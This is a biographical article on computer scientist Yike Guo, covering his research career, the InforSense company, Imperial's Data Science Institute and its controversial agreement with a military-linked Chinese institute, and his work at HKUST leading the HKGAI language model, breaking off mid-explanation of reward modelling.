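# Yike Guo: from data science at Imperial College London to provost of HKUST

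## Training in computational logic and the InforSense company

Yike Guo (郭毅可, also written Guo Yike), born in Shanghai in 1962, is a computer scientist who works on data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large datasets. He spent about three decades at Imperial College London, where he started a software company, InforSense, and later the university's Data Science Institute. Since 1 December 2022 he has been provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), responsible for academic strategy, teaching, research and academic staff. He also directs the centre that builds Hong Kong's publicly funded large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

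Most of the dates below come from two official biographies: *Yike Guo*, from Academia Europaea, of which he is a member, and *Professor Yike GUO, BSc, PhD*, from HKUST.

| Date | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| 1985 | First-class degree in computing science, Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| 1993 or 1994 | PhD in computational logic, Imperial College London |
| 1997–1999 | Lecturer, Department of Computing, Imperial |
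| 1998 | Terabyte Challenge Award, Supercomputing conference |
| 1999–2002 | Reader, Imperial |
| 1999–2008 | Founder and chief executive, InforSense |
| 2002 | Professor, Imperial; Most Innovative award, Supercomputing conference |
| 2005 | Best of Show award, Bio-IT World |
| 2008 | Fellow, British Computer Society |
| 2009–2017 | Chief innovation officer, IDBS |
| 2012–2017 | Chief technology officer, tranSMART Foundation |
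| 2014–2020 | Director, Data Science Institute, Imperial; part-time dean at Shanghai University |
| 2014 | Best Practice award, Bio-IT World |
| 2016 | "Top 10 Data Scientists in China", China National Information Centre |
| 2017 | Best Open Source Software award, ACM multimedia group; "Regius Professor in Computer Science (offered)" |
| 2018 | Fellow, Royal Academy of Engineering; member, Academia Europaea |
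| 2020–2022 | Vice-president for research and development, Hong Kong Baptist University |
| 2022– | Provost, HKUST |
| No date given | Fellow of the Hong Kong Academy of Engineering Sciences, the IEEE and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence |

Some entries in the table are uncertain. HKUST dates the PhD to 1994, while ICICIS's *Guo, Yi-Ke*, a 2019 conference biography, gives 1993. Guo may have finished his thesis in 1993 and received the degree in 1994. Some accounts say InforSense was founded in 1998, but Academia Europaea, the trade press and the company that later bought InforSense all give 1999, which is the safer date. It is also unclear whether Guo still holds his Imperial chair. Both official biographies list it as continuing, and neither calls him emeritus, but other accounts say he left Imperial for Hong Kong in late 2022.

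The oddest item is the Regius professorship, a chair that the British monarch creates. The word "offered" suggests that Guo never took it up. Academia Europaea does not name a university for it, and the HKUST biography does not mention it, so it does not belong among the posts he has held.

### A thesis on running definitions backwards

In *My research career in big data analysis*, an interview for Academia Europaea's Cardiff office, Guo (2020) recalled being one of Tsinghua's first PhD students after the Cultural Revolution, when the research environment in China was "quite primitive". He signed up for a one-year AI training programme at Imperial and stayed for a full PhD, moving from hardware to theoretical computer science. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, says in *Our Scientists* that he arrived in 1987 and could barely speak English. The year is slightly uncertain, because the same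 page dates the Data Science Institute to 2004, ten years too early.

John Darlington supervised his thesis, *Definitional constraint programming*. The title combines functional and constraint programming. In functional programming, the programmer writes definitions that the computer uses to work from inputs to outputs. In constraint programming, the programmer states how values relate to one another, and the computer finds the unknown ones. *The Definition and Implementation of a Computer Programming Language Based on Constraints* (Steele, 2004) describes a constraint program as a network of devices joined by wires, which carry the values the program can deduce.

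A small invented example shows what the combination buys. Suppose a programmer defines

fahrenheit(c) = 1.8 × c + 32

An ordinary functional language can run this definition in only one direction, returning 212 when c = 100. A system that treats the definition as a constraint can also find the c for which fahrenheit(c) = 50. It replaces the function's name with its definition, which gives 1.8 × c + 32 = 50. A solver for arithmetic constraints then subtracts 32 and divides by 1.8 to get c = 10, so the programmer doesn't have to write a separate inverse function.

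A constraint is harder to solve when it doesn't have exactly one solution. If square(x) = x × x, then square(x) = 9 has the solutions 3 and −3, and square(x) = −1 has no real solution, so the system has to search through alternatives and be able to report failure. Logic programming languages already searched this way, which helps explain why Darlington, Guo and H. M. Pull presented a paper on integrating functional and logic languages in Tokyo in June 1992.

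### The MapReduce claim

Guo and Darlington next worked on computers with many processors, again seeking to separate what a program computes from how a machine carries it out. In the 2020 interview, Guo made his largest claim about his early career, saying that in this work the two of them had introduced "an important concept called MapReduce which Google implemented in their database system".

MapReduce is a method for processing more data than one computer can handle. Google made it famous with a paper by Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, who explained it with the task of counting words. The programmer writes two functions. The first, map, takes a piece of the input and puts out the pair (word, 1) for each word in it. Take three lines of text:

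| Line | Output of map |
|---|---|
| the cat sat | (the, 1) (cat, 1) (sat, 1) |
| the dog sat | (the, 1) (dog, 1) (sat, 1) |
| the cat ran | (the, 1) (cat, 1) (ran, 1) |

The system next groups the pairs by word, so that "the" has a list of three ones, "cat" and "sat" have two each, and "dog" and "ran" have one each. The second function, reduce, adds up each list: the 3, cat 2, sat 2, dog 1, ran 1. Because each line and each word can be processed independently, three machines can share the first step and five the second, and the same two short functions will work on billions of lines.

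In the 1990s, Guo and Darlington worked on a framework for programming parallel computers. *Functional skeletons for parallel coordination* (1995), by Darlington, Guo and colleagues, presents the framework. *Structured parallel programming*, a paper by Darlington from about the same time, describes it in more detail and thanks Guo for help in preparing the paper. Programs in this framework have two layers. Ordinary Fortran or C does the sequential calculation, and a layer above it coordinates the processors, using ready-made building blocks called skeletons. One skeleton, map, applies the same operation to every element of an array. Another, fold, combines the elements in a tree, so to add eight numbers, the machine does four additions at once, then two, then one. The Imperial group built a prototype for the Fujitsu AP1000, a parallel computer, and Darlington reported that its programs could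 run as fast as hand-written low-level code.

An operation called send also came close to Google's gathering step. It moves elements to new positions in the array and collects those that arrive at the same position. A programmer who gave every word a number could probably have built the word count from map, send and fold.

Guo has a point about timing, since Dean and Ghemawat wrote the first version of their library in February 2003. But the two operations are much older than the Imperial work. In 1978 the American computer scientist John Backus argued for programming with functions in a well-known lecture, *Can Programming Be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?*. One of his sample programs, reproduced in Dercuano's *Why John Backus Was on the Wrong Track*, computes the inner product of two lists of numbers by multiplying every pair (map) and then adding the results together (reduce). For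 (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the first operation yields 4, 10 and 18, and the second yields 32. Dercuano's essay says such programs could already be written in the Lisp language of 1960.

Danelutto (2020) credits the idea of skeletons to Cole's PhD thesis of the late 1980s, rather than to Darlington and Guo, and says that several research groups in Europe and Japan then took it up. The academic survey *Algorithmic Skeletons* counts variants of map and fold among the most common skeletons.

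Dean and Ghemawat of Google wrote that their inspiration was the map and reduce operations "present in Lisp and many other functional languages". None of their 18 references is to work by Darlington or Guo, though one is to a paper from the 1996 edition of Euro-Par, the European conference where the two had presented their own paper a year earlier. The lack of a citation does not rule out influence, but only Guo's own account points to any.

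Google's addition was also substantial. Dean and Ghemawat built a system that keeps running when machines fail, on clusters of thousands of cheap PCs. In one test, they sorted about a terabyte of data and killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes several minutes in. The job took 933 seconds, compared with 891 without the interruption. Darlington's paper deals with a single parallel machine and has no comparable way of handling failures. Guo's phrase "database system" is also inaccurate. *MapReduce*, a 2024 University of Washington lecture, describes a programming model that was not designed as a database system and that newer systems such as Spark have since made obsolete.

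Lin and Dyer's textbook *Data-Intensive Text Processing with MapReduce* (2010) probably gives the fairest attribution. It credits Google with developing MapReduce from well-known principles going back several decades. Darlington and Guo were among those who applied those principles to parallel machines before Google did, but the publications do not support the much stronger claim that they created the concept.

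### Discovery Net

Guo had begun working on scientific data analysis by the mid-1990s, and his part in this work is easier to establish. The first large example is Discovery Net, an Imperial project that ran from October 2001 to March 2005 with £2.2 million from the EPSRC, a British research council. ICICIS lists it among the major projects to which Guo contributed. His colleague Moustafa Ghanem described the system in a set of slides, *Distributed Data Mining in Discovery Net*.

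Discovery Net offered the standard kinds of data mining. Classification sorts items into categories that people have already defined, as when a program learns from laboratory results which untested chemicals are likely to be active. Clustering groups items without predefined categories, and association mining looks for things that tend to occur together. The system also had tools for text, images, biology and chemistry. Its main selling point was the workflow, a diagram that connected all of these tools. Each box in the diagram is a data source or an analysis step, and each line carries the output of one box into the next. The scientist draws the diagram on a desktop computer, and middleware finds the databases and machines, wherever they are, and runs the steps in order.

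Genome annotation, the job of working out what each stretch of DNA does, shows why a biologist might want this. One group of programs searches a new sequence for genes and repeated stretches. A second takes the proteins that those genes encode, looks for relatives among known proteins and predicts their structure. A third connects the proteins to processes such as metabolism and cell death. The analysis used 15 databases and 21 applications. By Ghanem's count, a scientist doing the nucleotide part by hand needed 1,800 mouse clicks, 500 visits to web pages, 200 rounds of copying and pasting and three weeks, while the workflow ran in a few seconds. The comparison comes from the project itself and excludes the time it takes to build the workflow, but anyone who repeats the analysis clearly saves time.

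The team won the "Most Innovative Data Intensive Application" award for this system in a competition at the Supercomputing 2002 conference. Guo's other Supercomputing prize, the Terabyte Challenge Award of 1998, predates the project. Researchers also used Discovery Net to analyse mutations in the SARS virus and to compare satellite images taken before and after an earthquake. Matching a single satellite scene with the slow, accurate method took 24 processors ten hours.

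### InforSense and its sale

InforSense sold the same idea to companies. It started two years before Discovery Net, so it was not a product of that project, and the academic and commercial versions developed in parallel. According to Science|Business' *Imperial Innovations makes largest investment to date*, the company formed around Guo's research in the Department of Computing. Its main product in 2003 was the InforSense Knowledge Discovery Environment, formerly called Kensington Discovery Edition. KDnuggets (2003), a data-mining newsletter, described it as a tool for building reusable workflows that integrate, mine and visualise information.

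Training slides from InforSense show how a chemist at a drug company might use the software day to day. The chemist imports a table of compounds, some of which the laboratory has already tested against a disease target. One step turns each molecule into a "fingerprint", a string of marks showing which structural features it has. A classification step identifies which fingerprints go with activity, then ranks the untested compounds so that the laboratory can try the promising ones first. The chemist can save the workflow as a template for colleagues. The software also keeps a history of changes to the data, which matters because drug companies have to justify their decisions later.

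That last feature helped attract GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), whose cheminformatics department, which handled computing with chemical data, licensed the technology in November 2004. Stephen Calvert, its vice-president, said in KDnuggets' *Glaxosmithkline Selects Inforsense Technology For Cheminformatics Infrastructure* (2004) that GSK wanted to process growing quantities of data and also to capture key decisions "so they can be improved over time". GSK scientists would keep their in-house tools and connect them through InforSense. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline selects InforSense for cheminformatics* (2004), a company spokeswoman also named Aventis, AstraZeneca and Boehringer Ingelheim as customers. Besides chemistry, the software handled gene-expression experiments, which measure how active thousands of genes are at once, and searches for similar DNA sequences.

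InforSense (2008) announced that GSK had completed a pilot, sponsored by a European Commission programme, in which it sent data analysis to outside partners over a secure network. The evidence reasonably supports Guo's later remark that the pharmaceutical industry used the technology "broadly", at least for the largest firms, although the list of customers comes from the company and includes no figures for actual use. The Bio-IT World award of 2005 dates from the same period.

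InforSense sold for less than it had raised. According to Buyouts Insider's *Imperial Innovations sells InforSense*, it raised almost £10 million over three funding rounds from April 2003 onwards. One round brought in £5.3 million, including £1.6 million from Imperial Innovations, the firm that commercialised the university's research. This was Imperial Innovations' largest investment at the time. In June 2009 IDBS, a British company that sold data-management software to research laboratories, bought InforSense for £5.0 million in cash, plus a possible further payment of about £0.8 million that depended on performance.

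Imperial Innovations' stock-exchange notice, *Disposal of investment in InforSense* (2009), reports that the firm received £0.9 million for its 14.3% holding and some loan notes, and might receive a further £0.1 million. InforSense had made a loss in its last financial year. Susan Searle, Imperial Innovations' chief executive, called the sale "a satisfying outcome". The proceeds roughly matched the £1.0 million at which her firm then valued the stake, but were well short of the £1.6 million it had invested in a single round. The conference biography's word "merger" makes the deal sound rather better than it was, since investors as a whole could expect at most £5.8 million for a company that had raised nearly £10 million.

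IDBS wanted InforSense's technology for combining genetic and clinical data, and kept using it after the sale. GEN (2011), a biotechnology magazine, reported that IDBS had built partly on InforSense to make a 2010 product for finding biomarkers, the measurable signs of a disease or of a response to treatment. Guo had given up the chief executive's job before the sale. In its announcement of the purchase, IDBS (2009) listed him as founder and chief technology officer, under chief executive David Bennett. He became chief innovation officer at IDBS, a post he held until 2017 or 2018, and returned to a full academic role at Imperial. Guo told his interviewer that he began to work there with researchers in China, and then with Chinese companies, including Huawei.

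## The Data Science Institute and its partnership with a Chinese military-linked institute

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, became the first large corporate partner of Guo's next venture, Imperial's Data Science Institute (DSI). Huawei signed a memorandum of understanding with the university in July 2013. In January 2014 the two announced a joint laboratory for work on smart cities, energy and healthcare, as Labmate Online's *Data Science Innovation Lab Launch* (2014) reported. The institute opened on 1 April 2014, with Guo as founding director.

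Imperial justified the institute by arguing that many fields had run into the same problem at once. Smith wrote in *Global data science hub launches at Imperial College London* that the world had produced more data in the previous two years than in all earlier history. Imperial's researchers were already using sensors to study floods and satellites to study the Sun's effect on the climate. Guo said at the launch that the DSI would "harness" work of this kind, so the plan was to connect existing projects as well as start new ones.

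According to *Data Science Institute*, an undated Imperial College London booklet from about 2014 or 2015, the DSI served all of the university's faculties. A doctor or an astronomer with a large dataset could work with the institute's statisticians and computer scientists, who supplied storage, software and methods of analysis. The DSI also helped researchers find funding and partners, and advised the university on data policy. It planned to teach partly through optional modules in other departments' master's degrees. The institute was small for such a wide remit, with room for just over 50 researchers and collaborators.

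Companies paid for much of the equipment. Huawei donated most of the data centre. The accountancy firm KPMG was the partner in the Data Observatory, a room where a team could view its data on 48 surrounding screens and see how a decision would change the results. Zhejiang University, in eastern China, set up a joint laboratory at the DSI and agreed to fund doctoral students there. The institute relied largely on public grants for research projects.

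One of these projects, the DSI's Concinnity software, revived the idea behind Discovery Net and InforSense by letting users build an analysis from connected steps in a workflow. Modern cities have thousands of traffic, air-quality and energy sensors, usually in systems that cannot exchange data. Concinnity stored their readings in one place. It supported Digital City Exchange, a £5.9 million research programme on linking city services, in which Guo was a co-investigator.

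Another project shows why the institute wanted economists and lawyers as well as programmers. A phone app can ask for permission to read its user's location without revealing how often it will do so. Under the DSI's "pay-by-data" scheme, the user would exchange a stated amount of data for the app, and a separate service would release only that amount. A map app that someone opens once a day could then no longer track that person around the clock. The team built a prototype on a modified version of Android but left the question of how to price the data to future research.

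Guo's directorship probably ended in 2020, when he became a vice-president of Hong Kong Baptist University. Some accounts give the year as 2022, perhaps because he kept his Imperial chair in the meantime and moved to HKUST that December.

### Shared platforms for medical data

The DSI's largest projects were in medicine and depended on tranSMART, an open-source data warehouse that brings together data from many sources for searching and analysis. Imperial's booklet describes tranSMART once as an international effort led by the DSI and once as software to which the DSI was "a major contributor". The second description is safer, because an international consortium developed the software. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Yike Guo FREng* calls Guo a co-founder and the technical leader of the tranSMART Foundation, which ran the consortium.

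U-BIOPRED, a European study of severe asthma, was an early test. Patients can have similar symptoms for different biological reasons, so a drug that helps one may do nothing for another. Researchers looked for biomarkers that would tell these patients apart. The study's partners included 20 academic institutions, 10 drug companies and six patient organisations, in 12 countries. They followed groups of adults and children over time and added results from animals, laboratory samples and computer models. They also ran "omics" tests, which measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules in a sample at once.

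Data from so many places do not fit together by themselves. In this invented example, two hospitals record the same facts about their patients in different ways:

| Measurement | Patient at hospital A | Patient at hospital B | Shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air breathed out in one second | 2.4 litres | 2,100 millilitres | 2.4 litres; 2.1 litres |
| Smoking | 15 pack-years | "Smoker: yes" | Yes; yes |

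A program that ignored the units would rate the second patient's lungs as almost a thousand times as powerful as the first's. The project therefore has to choose one name, unit and code for each measurement and convert everyone's records to match, a process called harmonisation. The lung readings convert exactly, but the smoking records do not, because a pack-year means a packet a day for a year and nobody can work out from "yes" how much the second patient smoked. The shared database has to drop the detail from hospital A or leave a gap for hospital B. The project must finish this work before researchers can ask, for example, whether patients with weak lungs share a pattern of gene activity.

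For U-BIOPRED, the DSI combined tranSMART with a website that the partners could edit together. They used it to propose hypotheses, comment on one another's analyses and plan publications, and each analysis was linked to the data behind it. Imperial reported ten papers in preparation and a transfer of data to the UK's asthma registry. These results show that the partners used the system, but not yet that patients benefited. The work also won the 2014 Bio-IT World Best Practice award, which is listed among Guo's honours but also belongs to a large consortium.

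The funder, a European public–private partnership called the Innovative Medicines Initiative, then backed eTRIKS, a platform covering many diseases. Guo was its principal investigator. The platform built on tranSMART and could combine genetic data with scans, laboratory results and patient records. Researchers at Imperial and elsewhere in Europe used it for cancer, heart disease, and inflammatory and autoimmune disorders.

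Imperial put the budget of U-BIOPRED at €27 million and that of eTRIKS at €24 million over five years. A biography of Guo in Femtech Mindmaps, an online directory, gives €23 million for eTRIKS. These budgets covered the whole projects, so Guo's institute would have received only part of the money. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, more than 120 medical research institutes, as well as drug companies, used tranSMART, which is impressive for academic software. The figure does not measure how much each organisation used it, which may have been every day or for a single study.

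### TensorLayer and Guo's outside posts

In 2017 Guo won an award for open-source software from the multimedia group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), probably for TensorLayer, a deep-learning library he wrote with Imperial colleagues. Deep learning trains a network of many layers of simple calculations, with each layer passing its results to the next. In a network that recognises tumours in scans, for instance, the early layers might respond to edges and the later ones to whole shapes. TensorLayer supplies ready-made layers that a programmer can stack without writing out the mathematics of each. Guo had taken much the same approach with Darlington's skeletons and InforSense's workflows.

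Guo's move into deep learning came before the prize, since the DSI's early booklet already lists deep-learning research on epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. The prize suggests that his group had begun to make tools that other deep-learning researchers wanted.

While he directed the DSI, Guo also held his posts at IDBS and the tranSMART Foundation and was a part-time dean at Shanghai University. The deanship was non-executive, which normally means advising on a school's direction without running it day to day. Colleagues at Shanghai University were his co-authors on the papers that later caused controversy.

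Huawei's funding of Imperial also became contentious, but it continued after Guo had left the DSI. In January 2021 the council of Imperial's student union condemned the university's association with Huawei, citing the company's suspected part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Imperial's response to a freedom-of-information request, *IMPFOI-24-388, Funding from China, Russia and Iran*, lists four Huawei gifts of £800,000 each between 2020 and 2023, which paid for a professorship in wireless systems, outside Guo's institute.

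### The JARI agreement

In 2019 the DSI made a three-year agreement worth £3 million with the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute (JARI), which is owned by the Chinese state and has military links. Many of the public details come from a June 2024 report by UK-China Transparency, a small British charity that studies ties between the two countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Attempted Covert Military Drone Tie-Up With UK University* summarises the report.

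The agreement's stated aims were civilian. Imperial's data scientists and JARI were to set up a "Future Digital Ocean Innovation Centre", where they would forecast ocean conditions and develop deep-learning methods for ocean data. They would also put shipping documents on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, and use machine learning to improve how ports run. JARI would sponsor PhD students at the DSI. Some of this research could also serve a navy, since warships need information about waves and currents too.

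Guo signed the agreement himself, according to *Secrets and Power: China in the UK*, a documentary Channel 4 broadcast in November 2023. Imperial's student newspaper, *Felix*, covered the claims in "Imperial prof developed military drone tech with China, documentary claims". Channel 4 reported that Guo had first visited a JARI centre in Qingdao, and that JARI began sea trials of a military drone ship the same year.

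Officials viewed such partnerships much more favourably then. In July 2019 the DSI's news page carried a headline about a minister praising a "golden era" of British and Chinese cooperation in science and technology.

The most damaging document is an email in Mandarin that JARI sent to another member of Imperial's staff in 2018, before the agreement, proposing military uses for the research. UK-China Transparency obtained it from Imperial through a freedom-of-information request about the negotiations. The email chains that Imperial released contained no English translation of the proposal, so colleagues who could not read Chinese may have missed it.

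The email is good evidence of what JARI wanted but much weaker evidence about Guo. He could have read it, though nothing in Infosecurity Magazine's account shows that he received it or knew what it proposed.

Charles Parton, a China expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, told The Guardian in June 2024 that the partnership was "clearly highly inappropriate". In remarks reproduced in RUSI's *Chinese firm sought to use UK university links to access AI*, he argued that anyone could easily have found out that JARI made weapons, and that Imperial should have done so before it signed. This criticism does not depend on the email. It applies to Guo as director of the Data Science Institute, and at least as much to the university, which told The Guardian that its partnerships go through due diligence and regular review.

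Imperial ended the three-year agreement early, in March 2021, and returned the money it had received in advance. Guo had probably left the director's post by then. Imperial said it made the decision after considering export-control law, which requires a licence to send some technology and knowledge abroad, and consulting the government about national security. It also told Channel 4 that no research had taken place under the agreement.

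Imperial had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and the public evidence can test only part of it. The university's list of Chinese research funding from 2020/21 to 2023/24 includes the joint laboratory with Zhejiang University but not JARI. This is consistent with Imperial's statement that it returned the money. But the list starts too late to include an advance paid in 2019, and it cannot show whether anyone did any work.

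The timing suggests that Imperial was responding to a wider change in policy. Times Higher Education's *Imperial College London to close China-sponsored research centres* reports that in early 2021 the British tax and customs authority was preparing to tell as many as 200 academics that it was investigating them for possible breaches of export controls involving China. Imperial also had other partners like JARI. According to the Guardian, the university received more than £18 million between 2017 and 2022 from Chinese institutes and companies with military links. Imperial later closed other research centres with Chinese sponsors.

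The government has since become stricter. In April 2024 MI5, the domestic security service, warned the heads of 24 leading universities that hostile states were targeting their research. On 30 September 2026 it issued an alert about a different Chinese body, the China General Technology Research Institute, which it accused of funding research on behalf of China's state security service. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to that institute's projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

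### The papers on uncrewed vehicles

Separately, Guo and colleagues at Shanghai University published eight papers on uncrewed aircraft and boats between 2017 and 2020. Felix describes the papers' subjects as navigation, control and combat. Taipei Times (2023), reporting on the same documentary, described the work as using AI to control fleets of drone ships. Felix also mentions a 2022 paper on missile aerodynamics that Guo wrote with researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre.

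UK-China Transparency said that Guo's collaborators belonged to a Shanghai University marine drone institute that works with the Chinese military. It also said that the Chinese government had funded the research and that the research had a military purpose.

Guo told Channel 4 that the research was "basic", open and peer-reviewed. He said the papers were "written to help expand our existing base of scientific or technological knowledge", not to solve particular problems immediately. He said the applications they described were for "illustrative purposes" and the methods could also be useful in healthcare, environmental science and other fields.

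His point about openness is a strong argument that the work was not secret, because he published it under his own name, where any government could read it. It does not show that the work had no military value, since the Chinese navy could read it too. The claim that the applications were only illustrations is harder to accept for some of the papers, because one has the combat of uncrewed boats in its title and another is about intercepting intruders. It is much more convincing for the work on steering around obstacles, because survey boats and rescue craft also have to avoid them.

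British policy left a good deal of room for such research. Felix's *Neo-Imperialism*, a February 2022 article on Imperial's Chinese funding, explained that the official advice on foreign partners was not legally binding and left universities to judge the ethical and security risks. Export controls were binding, but neither Felix nor Infosecurity Magazine reports any finding that Guo had breached them. Guo's research papers show that he worked on subjects with clear military uses alongside colleagues whose institute reportedly had military ties, but they do not show that he gave anyone secret information or that the Chinese military used his methods.

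The documentary and the charity's report are also not fully independent of each other. Sam Dunning, who founded and directs UK-China Transparency, co-produced the Channel 4 programme, according to his RUSI biography, *Sam Dunning*. But the main facts do not depend on his work alone. Imperial has confirmed that it made the agreement, ended it and returned the money, and Guo defended the papers without disputing that he had written them.

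UK-China Transparency also reported that in June 2024 Guo was still a director of BGI Research Foundation UK, a company controlled by the Chinese genomics firm BGI Group. According to Infosecurity Magazine, BGI has worked with the Chinese military and the United States has imposed sanctions on it. The directorship links Guo to the firm but is not evidence that he did any military work.

Guo had been provost of HKUST for almost a year when the documentary appeared. That December, Felix described him as an emeritus professor at Imperial, which suggests that he no longer held a regular chair there.

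## Hong Kong Baptist University, HKUST and the city's own language model

The council of Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) appointed Guo vice-president for research and development, his first post in Hong Kong. HKBU (2019) announced the appointment that July, and he started on 1 January 2020. He was also dean of the graduate school. According to HKBU (2020), his job covered research strategy and facilities, postgraduate education, partnerships abroad and "knowledge transfer", which means getting research used outside the university.

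He helped set up six laboratories that each drew on several disciplines, much as Imperial's Data Science Institute had. HKBU's *A stronger management team* says he "revolutionised" the university's approach to research, and HKUST's *Meet the Provost* adds that HKBU's income from grants and knowledge transfer reached a record under him. Both accounts come from his employers and neither gives figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth he was responsible for.

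### The artificial choir

Guo's best-documented project at HKBU was about art. HKBU (2021) reported that in July 2021 Guo and Johnny Poon, a musician and the founding dean of HKBU's School of Creative Arts, won HK$52.8 million for it from the Research Grants Council, a public funder. HKBU's *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* gives the project's dates as November 2021 to October 2026. According to RTHK, the team wanted to collect large amounts of music, dance, film and visual art so that machines could learn how human artists work. It hoped the machines would then develop their own ways of creating.

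The public first saw the results on 14 July 2022, at the HKBU Symphony Orchestra's annual gala concert at Hong Kong City Hall. The South China Morning Post's *In warm-up for an AI Celine Dion* describes a choir of 320 synthetic voices singing "Pearl of the Orient", Lo Ta-yu's 1986 song about Hong Kong. The team had trained the choir on recordings of human voices, including the late pop star Leslie Cheung's. Poon wore sensors so he could conduct the choir and the orchestra together, and another program generated images from the lyrics and music.

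Virtual dancers also performed to Ravel's *Daphnis et Chloé*. Professionals from the Hong Kong Dance Company labelled the emotional and aesthetic links between music and movement to give the program examples. Some of the choreography imitated a newly discovered species of box jellyfish, according to GovInsider's *How the Hong Kong Baptist University is creating an AI*, an article about Huawei's support for the work.

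HKBU billed the choir as the first in the world to perform a choral piece with Chinese lyrics, a fairly narrow record. The concert was good evidence that the software could sing alongside a live orchestra, but weaker evidence of machine creativity, since Lo had written the song and the dancers had made many of the judgements about movement.

### Provost of HKUST

Guo moved to HKUST as provost after less than three years. A provost usually ranks second to the president. Deans report to the provost, who has a large say in which academics to hire and promote, which degrees to offer and how to divide money between schools. According to The Standard, HKUST's president, Wei Shyy, expected Guo to keep the campus "progressive and open" and to promote joint work with the university's sister campus in Guangzhou.

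The clearest example of what HKUST has done under Guo is its use of generative AI in teaching. The university says it was the first in Hong Kong to adopt the technology. In April 2025 it also became the first to try HKGAI V1, the local language model, which until then only civil servants had used. HKUST's *Chat with HKGAI V1* (2025) announced free access for staff and students on a platform that already offered GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and DeepSeek-R1. The university suggested using the chatbot in class discussions and to work through arguments, and promised training for lecturers.

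The announcement contains no rules on using AI in exams or coursework. Guo said AI had made education "more inclusive and personalized", but HKUST gave no results to support this.

He has received further honours from mainland China, including the outstanding contribution prize of the 2022 Wu Wenjun AI awards and, in November 2025, election as an international member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In October 2026 he was still provost of HKUST and director of the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), according to Xie's (2026) article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *AI“香港仔”来了* ("The AI 'Hong Kong kid' is here").

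### HKGAI and its money

HKGAI opened in October 2023. HKUST leads it with four other Hong Kong institutions. It is one of 30 research centres under InnoHK, a government programme that funds collaborations between local and foreign universities. HKUST dates Guo's directorship only from 2024.

Hong Kong had a practical reason to want its own model. Xie writes that the city relied on foreign commercial systems, which restricted their services there and raised worries about data security. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reported that in mid-2024, when the government was already testing a document tool from HKGAI, OpenAI was planning extra steps to block access to its services.

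In *Large language models developed in Hong Kong*, a written reply to a legislator in April 2025, the Hong Kong government estimated HKGAI's research and operating costs at about HK$235 million (US$30 million). It had no separate figure for any one model, so the cost of V1 is unknown.

HKGAI began as a publicly funded centre, but private money is nearly as important. In March 2025 a property company and a related charity gave HK$200 million for a public chatbot, according to the Hong Kong government's *FS witnesses Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and Sino Group donate $200 million*. That November, Guo said the centre would depend on donations from then on.

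### How HKGAI made V1

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It calculates the prediction using a huge set of numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Few organisations can afford such training, so HKGAI took a finished model and trained it further, a process called fine-tuning.

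The finished model was based on one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence allowing anyone to modify it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that the underlying DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper with Guo as corresponding author, reports 685 billion for the Hong Kong model. The two counts probably differ because DeepSeek's published files include an extra module of about 14 billion parameters.

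HKGAI used "full-parameter" fine-tuning, so training could change every one of those numbers. Another method needs less computing power because it freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. For a block of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts all one million. The add-on might consist of two strips, one 1,000 × 8 and the other 8 × 1,000, which multiply together to give a correction for the whole block. That leaves only 16,000 numbers to train but limits how far the model can change.

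The full method needs far more hardware. Standard training software uses roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter itself and the records used to adjust it. For 685 billion parameters, that is about 11 terabytes, or the entire memory of nearly 140 of the Nvidia H800 chips on which HKGAI trained V1. The estimate is rough, but it explains why the centre has complained from the start about a shortage of computing power.

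According to Xie, HKGAI needed just over a month to adapt DeepSeek's model, and it launched V1 on 25 February 2025. But the government called V1 an update of HKGAI's existing local model, and civil servants had been trying out the document tool since mid-2024.

### Cantonese and local corrections

Language was the hard part, because Hong Kong people write in Chinese and English and speak Cantonese, Mandarin and English. China Daily (2024), a state-owned newspaper, reported that 6.3 million residents, or 88.2% of the population, speak Cantonese. Yet they mostly write formal documents in standard Chinese, which is closer to Mandarin. "He isn't here" is 他不在這裏 in standard Chinese and 佢唔喺度 in Cantonese, and the two sentences share no characters. Training a model on many Hong Kong newspapers and laws therefore may not teach it how people talk.

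HKGAI tried to fill the gap with news interviews and everyday conversations, but Han and colleagues say that V1 relied heavily on public datasets and that the new local collection was limited. They also tested whether the model answered in the user's own language. It did so every time in written Chinese and English. In spoken Cantonese, it did so 97.8% of the time without web search and 94.5% with it. A version that reasoned at length before answering did so in spoken Cantonese 81.1% of the time without search.

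HKGAI needed a different kind of data for local knowledge. It wrote questions about values, mathematics, programming and science, collected a model's answers, and paid or recruited local people to correct them. For example, if a tenant asked how to recover a deposit and the model cited mainland Chinese law, an annotator would rewrite the answer to fit Hong Kong law. HKGAI then trained a second model, HKValue-Aligner, on the original and corrected answers until it could make similar corrections. This way, a modest amount of human work could produce a much larger set of such pairs.

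The pairs went into reinforcement learning from human feedback. HKGAI first trained a "reward model" to give each answer a score, r, using this formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

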